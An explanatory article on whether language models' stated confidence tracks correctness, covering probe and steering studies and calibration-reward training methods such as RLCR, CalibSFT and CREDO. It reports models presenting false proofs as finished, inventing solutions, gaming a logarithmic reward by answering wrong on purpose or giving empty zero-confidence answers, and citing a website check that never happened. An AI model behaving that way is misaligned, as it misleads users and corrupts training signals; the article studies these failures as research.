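Suppose a researcher asks for proofs of 100 conjectures, half of them false, and the model claims to prove all the true ones. At GPT-5.5's rate, it would also claim to prove about 14 of the false ones, so 78% of the conjectures it claimed to prove would be true. At Claude Opus 4.6's rate, it would claim to prove about 48 of the false ones, and that share would be 51%, compared with 50% of the original 100. Even the proofs of true conjectures might contain invalid steps.

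Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports on a test in which paid experts graded AI systems' answers to ten research problems in 2026. The best system solved six or seven, depending on how strictly one judged borderline proofs, but a basic model that got stuck tended to evade the difficulty or invent a solution.

OpenAI's October release could have provided much better evidence, because its model failed on thousands of the problems it received. The model's claims of success deserve considerable trust if it reported those failures, but little if it wrote thousands of false proofs that the company filtered out. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems the model didn't solve. Readers would also need the model's replies to those problems to work out how often it was right when it claimed to have a proof.

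## Signals of correctness inside the model

A model that presents a false proof as finished may still contain some sign of the error in its internal computation. If so, researchers could detect that sign directly instead of relying on what the model writes. Results from P(True), which uses the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, suggested that models have some information of this kind.

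### How probes and steering work

A language model represents each token and its context as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The model's layers revise this list one after another, and the final version determines the probability of each possible next token. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, but a weighted sum of many can carry information.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of this kind. Researchers ask the model many questions, save its activations at a fixed point, such as the end of the question, and mark each answer right or wrong. A statistical program then chooses weights that give right answers high scores and wrong answers low ones:

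score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The researchers then test the probe on new questions. The model stays the same throughout and never receives the score.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they are opposite.

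A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's output. Steering tests for an effect. Researchers take the model's average activations when it states high confidence and subtract its average activations when it states low confidence. They then add a multiple of the difference, v, while the model writes:

new h = h + αv

If the stated confidence rises when α is positive and falls when it is negative, the direction influences what the model reports.

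### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, applied both methods to three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). They took questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and from MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In one prompt they asked the model only for a solution, and in another they asked only how confident it was that it could solve the problem.

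The paper defines accuracy as the share of right answers in 50 attempts at the same question. On new questions, a probe of Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy. A separate probe explained up to 85% of the variation in verbalized confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, and the paper reports the same separation for all three models and four datasets.

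A cosine near zero between two probes is weaker evidence that they measure different things than it may seem. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Orthogonal probes can also give identical readings, for example when each probe reads only one activation and the two activations always have the same value.

Miao and Ungar removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, enough that a probe could no longer predict it. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they removed directions that predicted confidence instead, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. Information about accuracy and information about confidence are therefore largely, but not completely, separate.

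To find the steering direction, the researchers asked each question with 11 different instructions, which called for anything from extreme caution to none. They compared high and low confidence within each question, so the question's difficulty cancelled out. On MATH, steering moved Mistral's average stated confidence from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. A direction calculated from MATH also worked on other datasets, but much less well for Qwen, whose confidence on MMLU moved only between 58% and 69%.

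Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect". They recalculated the directions for accuracy and confidence by subtracting average activations. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. When the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so activations that went with higher confidence tended to go with lower accuracy. Steering confidence under this joint prompt also made the answers less accurate.

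The name is misleading because the joint prompt asks for the confidence figure before the solution. The researchers took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the effect must come from the request to solve the problem, not from written reasoning. It doesn't contradict the finding that confidence stated after a trace usually follows accuracy more closely than confidence stated before it. The paper says the joint prompt worsens calibration, but its calibration table doesn't compare the two prompts.

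### Steering the report towards the internal estimate

Miao and Ungar used the two directions to correct the models' stated confidence. First, a probe uses the model's activations at the end of the prompt to estimate its chance of solving the problem. The system then looks up how much steering, on average, makes the model state that figure, and applies that amount while the model rates its confidence. The model solves the problem in a separate run, so the steering can't affect the solution. The table gives the ECE on MATH.

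| Model | Without steering | With steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The paper describes these reductions as four- to sevenfold, but its figures range from 3.4- to 10.6-fold. The Brier scores after steering, 0.021 to 0.035, look very low because the researchers compared average confidence with the success rate over 50 attempts, not with single right or wrong answers, on which even a perfect forecaster would score worse.

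Steering adds no information about correctness beyond the probe's estimate, which a program could display to the user directly. However, the experiment shows that steering can change a model's stated confidence without retraining the model or changing its solutions.

Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the information needed for accurate confidence but fail to report it. Guo and colleagues offer some support in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, where they found that training a model to report confidence sharpened a structure already present in the pre-trained model. Whether this information amounts to self-knowledge is a separate question.

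### Confidence that matches the inside but not the world

Gani and colleagues asked whether the wording of a reasoning trace matches the model's internal confidence. They call this faithfulness, and score each step as:

F = 1 − |D − C|

D is how decisive the step sounds, as rated by another language model, and C is the model's internal confidence in the step. Both run from 0 to 1. A step with a D of 0.9 and a C of 0.6 scores 0.7.

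Three methods estimate a model's confidence in a reasoning step. Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) combines the probabilities of the tokens in the step, using the model's activations to find links with the step before. It then computes a weighted average of this new value (40%) and the confidence carried over from the previous step (60%). DeepConf uses only token probabilities. Sampling consistency restarts the model just before the step, generates ten continuations, and counts how many agree with the original.

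DeepConf shows how much a confidence score can depend on the way it is calculated from token probabilities. It averages −log P over the five most likely tokens, divides by 8, and caps the result at 1. If the probabilities are 96%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the result is 0.46. A step made of such tokens would score only 0.46 for faithfulness if it sounded completely certain, even though the model gave each token a 96% probability.

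The study covered seven models and five datasets. It tested two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, on all five datasets: AIME (competition mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), *Humanity's Last Exam*, LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR. The other five models were the full DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares a dataset on which DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B did well with the one on which they did worst.

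| | DeepSeek-R1-8B: AIME | DeepSeek-R1-8B: Humanity's Last Exam | QwQ-32B: AIME | QwQ-32B: Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 62.8% | 6.3% | 86.9% | 11.2% |
| Decisiveness | 0.834 | 0.680 | 0.753 | 0.545 |
| Confidence, RCC | 0.763 | 0.714 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| Confidence, DeepConf | 0.909 | 0.726 | 0.795 | 0.607 |
| Confidence, sampling | 0.734 | 0.653 | 0.787 | 0.700 |
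| Faithfulness, RCC | 0.788 | 0.760 | 0.777 | 0.710 |
| Faithfulness, DeepConf | 0.788 | 0.785 | 0.766 | 0.742 |
| Faithfulness, sampling | 0.661 | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.660 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy was 56.5 points lower on *Humanity's Last Exam* than on AIME, but its decisiveness was only 0.154 lower, and all three estimates of its internal confidence stayed above 0.65. These scores are averages over the steps of a trace, and a failed solution can contain many correct steps, so a decisiveness of 0.68 on *Humanity's Last Exam* doesn't mean the model gave its final answers a 68% chance of being right. Still, almost all of those answers were wrong, and a reader would get little warning of this from the tone.

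Its faithfulness score hardly changed between the two datasets because the formula doesn't include correctness. A model that sounds 90% certain, has an internal confidence of 90% and gives a wrong answer gets a perfect score of 1. Readers could therefore learn the model's internal confidence from faithful wording, which is what Yona and colleagues propose "I am confident" should mean. The wording would help them find errors only if internal confidence tracked correctness.

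If decisiveness and internal confidence were unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, they would differ by a third on average, giving a faithfulness score of 0.67. The scores based on sampling are about that high. The comparison is rough because real confidence values cover a narrower range, but the rank correlations between decisiveness and internal confidence for single steps were also low: 0.16 for sampling, 0.21 for RCC and 0.45 for DeepConf.

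The choice of estimator can reverse a comparison between models. Averaged over the five datasets, DeepSeek-R1-8B was more faithful than QwQ-32B when measured with RCC and DeepConf, but slightly less faithful when measured with sampling.

Reasoning training made models sound more cautious without lowering their internal confidence. On SuperGPQA, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than the ordinary version on decisiveness (0.584 against 0.959) and faithfulness (0.642 against 0.884), but its RCC confidence was slightly higher (0.925 against 0.911). Prompts that asked models to express their uncertainty barely changed faithfulness.

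### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A probe that predicts right answers may only be detecting easy questions. In an example from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a test mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training ended, so a probe could predict most errors just by detecting "2025" in the question. The paper recommends comparing every probe with a classifier that uses only visible features, such as the question's year, subject, length and keywords. Only the probe's advantage over this classifier is evidence of information inside the model.

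Miao and Ungar derive their steering direction from comparisons within the same question, but their accuracy probe compares different questions, so differences in question difficulty could explain much of the probe's success.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used one model's activations to predict another model's success, to test whether probes detect only question difficulty. If they do, the other model's activations should work just as well as the model's own. On full test sets, they usually did. But the models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a signal of whether Llama would succeed also predicted whether Qwen would.

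The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better than the other model's did. The advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA when a larger model was added to the comparison. There was no advantage in mathematics, probably because success on a factual question depends on what the model has memorized, whereas the same mathematics problems tend to be hard for similar models.

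This weakens the case that Miao and Ungar's calibration results show self-knowledge, because those results come from MATH, one of the two mathematics datasets on which Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage. Miao and Ungar's probe could still give useful estimates, but another model of similar ability might give the same estimates just by reading the problem.

Other comparisons between models support the same conclusion. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether answers to MMLU questions were right, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text could detect false content in other models' text, and concluded that the probes mostly capture features common to all the models.

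*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives evidence that models have special access to information about themselves. A model's own explanations helped predict its behavior better than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. But predicting a model's behavior is different from predicting whether its answers will be correct.

Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty fixed. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made this comparison with a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin applied a probe to the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on synthetic logic problems, using only traces that did not yet contain an answer. On the first set of questions, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for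 token probabilities.

On a second set of 1,164 questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. Question difficulty could therefore account for much of the signal, but not all of it. In 73 pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

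A language model that read only the same 48 tokens of text did about as well as the probe, so a careful reader could also have found much of the information in the text. The test on school mathematics problems was inconclusive, partly because the probed model got 95% of them right.

### New kinds of question

A probe trained on one kind of question may fail on another because it has learned features of the training questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every detector tested did no better than chance on new datasets. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes of Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of material they were trained on. But one trained on a special form of lying scored about 0.28 on other true and false statements. Chance is 0.5, so this probe usually ranked them backwards.

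Other probes transfer much better. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector on each of four datasets and tested it on the others, with AUROCs mostly between 0.72 and 0.88. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on trivia predicted whether the model would answer correctly on other factual datasets before it wrote anything, and did so better than its verbalized confidence.

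The differences may depend on how far the new questions are from the old ones, and on what information the probe uses. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, improved transfer by removing the part of an answer's activations that lies in the same direction as the question's activations. This fits the suspicion that ordinary probes rely partly on the subject of the question. Training on varied material also helps. In both *DRIFT* and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them.

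### Whether the model uses the information

A probe may find information that doesn't affect the model's behavior. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to identify the right option and another to identify the option the model would choose. Both succeeded, but they often pointed to different options. The paper takes this to mean that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. The first probe may instead have learned part of the task from the answer key it was trained on.

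*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides stronger evidence that models use their internal confidence signals. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline. The model declined less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence. The researchers calculated the steering direction only from questions the model had answered correctly, so the direction did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

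However, high confidence here meant a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. The steering direction may therefore partly represent the choice to decline, and adding or subtracting it would then change that choice directly. A statistical analysis attributed most of the effect of steering to shifts in confidence among the options, and less to a change in the rule for declining.

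Stated confidence also seems to draw on an internal signal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that information about confidence forms while a model writes its answer, before anyone asks for a rating, and that the model retrieves it later. This information explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. This is compatible with Miao and Ungar's finding, because a model could consistently retrieve the same signal even if that signal tracked accuracy poorly.

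An outside system can use a signal that the model does not use. When Kirin discarded the 30% of answers that a probe rated lowest, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.2 points. But his attempts to use such signals to improve the model's answers all failed, including steering and giving more computation to questions that the probe rated as hard.

### What an internal signal can show about validity

A reliable probe could flag wrong answers that a model presents with confidence, but it would not necessarily flag invalid reasoning. Miao and Ungar, Ashuach and colleagues, and Kirin all trained their correctness probes on final answers. A probe trained this way would learn to give 16/64 = 1/4 a high score because the answer is correct, even if the model had reached it by cancelling the sixes.

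If a model has memorized the answer to a well-known problem, its activations may contain a strong and accurate signal that the answer is right, even if the derivation it writes is invalid. And the best evidence for self-knowledge comes from factual questions, which may involve recall but no inference.

Researchers could train a probe on individual reasoning steps that human graders or a proof checker had marked valid or invalid. If the probe outperformed a classifier that reads only the text of the steps, and also worked on new kinds of problems, a high score would be good evidence that a step was valid.

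Activations might also help with Peirce's problem of telling which habit produced an inference. A model that writes 16/64 = 1/4 may have recalled the value, divided both numbers by 16, or deleted the 6 from each. If researchers could distinguish these processes from the activations, they could identify digit deletion before it led the model to write 16/65 = 1/5. They would still have to check the arithmetic to know that deleting digits is a bad habit.

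## Training models with a reward for accurate confidence

A probe can estimate from a model's activations whether an answer is right, but chat users see only what the model writes. Developers can try to make a model's stated confidence more accurate by rewarding that accuracy during training. The usual reward for checkable tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of stated confidence, so a model isn't penalized for always claiming to be certain.

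In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. They call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A program then checks the answer and calculates the reward.

### How the reward works

The reward for one response is:

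R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. The squared term is the answer's Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the true probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is:

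p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c²

= 2pc − c²

= p² − (c − p)²

Both incentives appear in the last line. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when c = p, because any other value makes the squared term positive. The expected reward is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

In the earlier example, answer A is right for 60% of questions and answer B for 40%. Choosing A with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and choosing B with 40% confidence earns 0.16. The model should always choose A, as under the ordinary reward, but now it should also write "60%".

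The reward for a right answer must be large enough. If it were 0.5 instead of 1, the best expected reward would be p² − 0.5p, where p is the model's chance of being right. This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so a model with a 30% chance of being right would do better by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues removed the reward for right answers, their model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

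### Why a logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score used in pre-training is also a proper scoring rule. If it replaced the Brier score, a right answer would earn 1 + log c and a wrong one log(1 − c). A model that reports its true probability would then expect:

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer, plus a logarithmic score for its stated confidence. If its answer has probability p = 0.2 of being correct, its expected reward is highest when it states a confidence of 0.2. With natural logarithms, that reward is 0.2 − 0.32 − 0.18, or about −0.30. But an answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, earns log 1 = 0, so the model does better by deliberately answering wrong. Honest attempts have a positive expected reward only when p is above about 0.65.

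The rules differ in how heavily they penalize uncertainty. Even when a model's confidence is perfectly accurate, the Brier penalty averages p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is correct. This is never more than p, the average reward for correctness. The logarithmic penalty exceeds p on hard questions, so a model can score higher by failing on purpose. A larger reward for right answers would shrink the range where this happens, but no finite reward would remove it.

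Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with zero confidence. Trained with the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. Trained with the logarithmic score, it answered −1 almost every time and got none right.

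The same thing didn't happen on real questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, a model trained with the logarithmic score got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for the version trained with the Brier score. Training doesn't always find the strategy with the highest reward, so the outcome described in the proof can happen but isn't certain.

### Results on familiar and new tasks

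For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues started with the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-7B and trained it once on HotpotQA and once on mathematics problems. HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the 20,000 training questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

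For comparison, they trained the same model with the ordinary reward and asked for its confidence afterwards. They also trained a separate model to read its solutions and estimate the chance that each was right. The table gives results on the kind of task used in training and averages over five or six other sets of questions.

| Training | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: ECE | Familiar: AUROC | New: accuracy | New: ECE | New: AUROC |
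|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA comparison) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with separate model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| None (mathematics comparison) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
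| The same, with separate model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR made confidence far more accurate on familiar tasks, with almost no loss in answer accuracy. The HotpotQA model trained with the ordinary reward gave nearly every answer a confidence between 85% and 100%, so its confidence couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration only on the new tasks, although the paper's abstract doesn't make that distinction. On familiar tasks the ECE fell, because the model stayed very confident and was right more often.

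RLCR was very overconfident on some new tasks and very underconfident on others, which its averages don't show. The model trained on HotpotQA got only 12% of the hard factual questions in SimpleQA right, and its ECE there was 0.34, mostly from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA it got 91% right and its ECE was 0.30, mostly from underconfidence. The ordinary model's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.09, because its confidence was always high and the test was easy.

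SimpleQA includes a question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The ordinary model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, while the RLCR model answered David W. Schiedek with 25% confidence. Both were wrong, but the RLCR model's low confidence warned the reader that its answer might be false.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. The RLCR model's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 when it skipped the analysis, and the ordinary model still had an ECE of 0.34, down from 0.37, when it wrote one.

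### Models that start out too confident

RLCR helped less on HotpotQA when Damani and colleagues applied it to the newer Qwen3-8B. The ECE was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the ordinary reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such limits in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, and most models almost never write a low confidence score.

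The paper uses the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of a model's confidence scores before reinforcement learning. The researchers drew ten responses to each training question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence score below 0.5, and the scores for wrong answers also clustered at a few high values.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on the benchmark MinervaMath than on MATH-500, while its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The model had learned roughly how confident to be on average, but it did not lower its confidence enough on harder material.

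Wang and colleagues explain the cause with a formula for how strongly training raises the model's internal score for writing a particular figure:

gradient = π × (u − J)

Here π is the probability that the model writes a given confidence figure, u is the average reward for that figure, and J is the average reward over all the figures it might write. For example, a model might write either 0.9 or 0.4 for a response that has a 40% chance of being right. Counting only the confidence penalty, the average reward is −0.49 for writing 0.9 and −0.24 for writing 0.4.

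If the model writes 0.9 in 98% of cases, J is −0.485, and the gradient towards 0.4 is:

0.02 × (−0.24 + 0.485) = 0.0049

If it writes both figures equally often, J is −0.365, and the gradient is:

0.5 × (−0.24 + 0.365) = 0.0625

The push towards the better figure is about 13 times as strong in the second case. Many training algorithms also rescale the rewards, which changes these numbers, but rare figures still get little reinforcement. If a figure has a 2% probability, 85% of groups of eight responses won't include it.

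The evidence that RLCR fails to improve discrimination is mixed. During training with RLCR and two similar methods, AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. But on eight mathematical benchmarks, the finished RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.824, up from 0.719 before training. The gap may arise because the training procedure kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, which excludes easy comparisons between questions the model always solves and questions it never does. The criticism that the model's confidence responds weakly to difficulty is better supported.

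### Teaching a wider range of confidence first

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They draw 50 responses to each training question and calculate the share that are right, q. They then replace the confidence figure in each response with a target:

target = 0.5q + 0.5z

If 20 of the 50 responses are right, q is 0.4. Right responses get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the average target is still 0.4. The target therefore reflects both the difficulty of the question and whether the particular response is correct.

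The model solved many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1. To stop the model from learning to write only these extremes, the researchers selected 349 responses for each of 100 target values. They trained it to imitate the confidence figures in all of these responses, but the reasoning and answers only in the correct ones, so it wasn't trained to repeat its own mistakes.

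The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematical benchmarks, which resemble its training questions, and eight general ones, which don't.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | General: accuracy | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
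| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The two stages worked better together than either did alone. CalibSFT alone made the model worse at ranking its answers to general questions, but adding RLCR more than reversed this loss. Starting from CalibSFT also improved the average ECE and AUROC of four other methods that reward accurate confidence. With both stages, the model used many more confidence values. On the general questions, the spread was equivalent to about seven equally common values after RLCR alone and about 73 after CalibSFT followed by RLCR.

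A wider spread of confidence scores can raise the ECE on a particular test. DCPO, one of the other methods, had an ECE of only 0.02 on the reading test DROP because its confidence clustered near its accuracy of 83%. After CalibSFT, the ECE rose to 0.14, but the AUROC also rose, from 0.59 to 0.76, so the confidence scores were more useful for finding mistakes.

CalibSFT leaves substantial overconfidence on hard factual questions. The model trained with both stages got 21% of its answers right on PopQA and 25% on WebQuestions, and its expected calibration error was still 0.32 and 0.36.

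### Reading confidence instead of writing it

In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that the trouble comes from having the model write its confidence as text. When the model picks the figure at random, the randomness adds to its Brier score. For the same response, a model that writes 0.8 half the time and 1.0 the other half scores 0.01 worse on average than one that always writes 0.9. A model can avoid this penalty by always writing the same figure for a given response, and it could still write different figures for different responses. But the models Fan and colleagues tested used only a handful of figures, with or without a reward for calibration.

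Their method, CREDO, sets aside two tokens, H and L, and asks for one of them after the answer. The confidence is the relative probability of H:

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

A program calculates c from the two probabilities, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. During training the algorithm compares c with a target t and reduces (c − t)² directly. It knows the direction and size of the error for every response, whereas RLCR has to wait until the model happens to write a better figure. The correction is proportional to:

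(c − t) × c(1 − c)

The second factor makes corrections small when c is very close to 0 or 1, so CREDO can also be slow to correct extreme confidence. However, it doesn't depend on chance to find the right value.

CREDO also uses the model's confidence to improve its answers. It gives more weight in training to responses whose confidence didn't match the result, such as a wrong answer given 90% confidence or a right answer given 10%. Fan and colleagues report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared, on both mathematics and programming, and that it improved decisions about when to abstain.

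Reading probabilities from a model trained to write its confidence helps much less. When Wang and colleagues calculated a weighted average over the digits the RLCR model might write, its AUROC on mathematics rose only from 0.824 to 0.836, and its ECE stayed at about 0.15. CREDO's advantage must therefore depend on training the probability directly. A practical drawback of CREDO is that users see the confidence only if the developer's software displays it.

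*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) also measures confidence from token probabilities, but doesn't use reinforcement learning. The model trains on its own correct solutions to problems and learns to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each of its solutions is correct. A common form of self-training discards wrong solutions, so the model never practises recognizing them. On a set of mathematics problems, EPICAR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.196 to 0.131 and raised its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.797. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, AUROC rose from 0.408 to 0.637 but ECE worsened from 0.101 to 0.297, so the method may need a fairly capable model.

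### Separate reports before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence once before reasoning and again after, with a different target each time. Say the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. Before reasoning, nothing distinguishes the attempts, so the target is 25% for all eight. After reasoning, the target is 100% for the two right answers and 0% for the six wrong ones. The model gets the usual reward for a right answer, minus a penalty for each report based on the squared difference between the stated confidence and its target.

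The researchers tested *CALIBER* on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, it gave the smaller model an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method with a single report did. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC for that model, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the highest. For the larger model, it had the best ECE but not the best Brier score or AUROC. On new tasks, it had the best ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA, but not on SimpleQA.

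The change between the two reports may itself be useful to the user. A drop from 80% to 30% would mean that the model first rated itself likely to solve the problem, then rated its own solution as probably wrong.

*CALIBER* differs from CREDO and CalibSFT on the right target for confidence stated after an answer. Both CREDO and CalibSFT mix the result of the response with the model's success rate on the question. The mixture is less noisy than the result alone, which is either 0 or 1, but it pulls the confidence in good and bad responses towards the same value. With CalibSFT's settings, a response with a 90% chance of being right, on a question the model usually solves 40% of the time, has an average target of about 66%. This bias matters less in CalibSFT if RLCR follows, because RLCR scores each response only on its own result. CREDO uses the mixed target throughout training.

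### What the reward measures

In all these methods, an answer counts as right if a checker accepts it. For HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key. For a question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the key gives "Lithuanian-born French", and the RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. Many readers would accept that answer, but the checker wouldn't, so the reward would push the model's confidence in it towards zero. If a checker rejected a tenth of all right answers at random, a model that was always right would learn to state 90% confidence. To reduce such errors in mathematics, the researchers trained only on problems with numerical answers.

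The checkers also don't assess the reasoning. A model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes and reports 95% confidence earns 0.9975, the same reward it would earn by dividing the numerator and denominator by 16. But training on many fractions could still teach it to report low confidence when it uses this method. Striking out the shared digit works for only four of the 360 fractions counted earlier, so a model that always did it and couldn't recognize the exceptions would earn the most by reporting about 1% confidence. The habit would then be judged by its general results, as Peirce proposed, but only if the training questions include enough cases where it fails.

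The reward also doesn't require the stated reasons for doubt to be true. One problem is to count the different films watched by five friends, who watched some of them together. The RLCR model answered 71 with 60% confidence, but the right answer is 63. In its analysis, the model gave an ambiguous phrase in the question as the reason for its doubt. Its answer was wrong because it hadn't subtracted the repeats for films that only some of the friends watched together. For the Jerlov Award, the analysis included the claim that the society's website didn't name the winner, though the model had not looked at any website.

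More specific analyses helped with mathematics. Damani and colleagues first trained a model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 and then applied RLCR, which raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78. On new tasks, however, its accuracy fell to 43.8%, largely because it often put a number in the answer field for questions unrelated to mathematics. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

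### Tasks without an answer checker

Much of what people ask of models, such as legal advice or a project plan, has no answer key. A developer could train confidence on checkable questions and hope that the calibration carries over to other requests. RLCR's results on new tasks give some support for this, but those tasks all had answer keys, which were needed to measure calibration, and most were questions with short answers. Even on these tasks, the lowest average ECE that Damani and colleagues report is 0.17.

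Another option is to train the model on a signal that doesn't require a checker. Wang and colleagues compared several such signals as targets for supervised fine-tuning and tested the resulting models on mathematics.

| Source of the confidence target | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.332 | 0.719 |
| Success rate and correctness (CalibSFT) | 0.177 | 0.797 |
| Token probability | 0.242 | 0.747 |
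| Another model's judgment | 0.323 | 0.711 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.394 | 0.577 |

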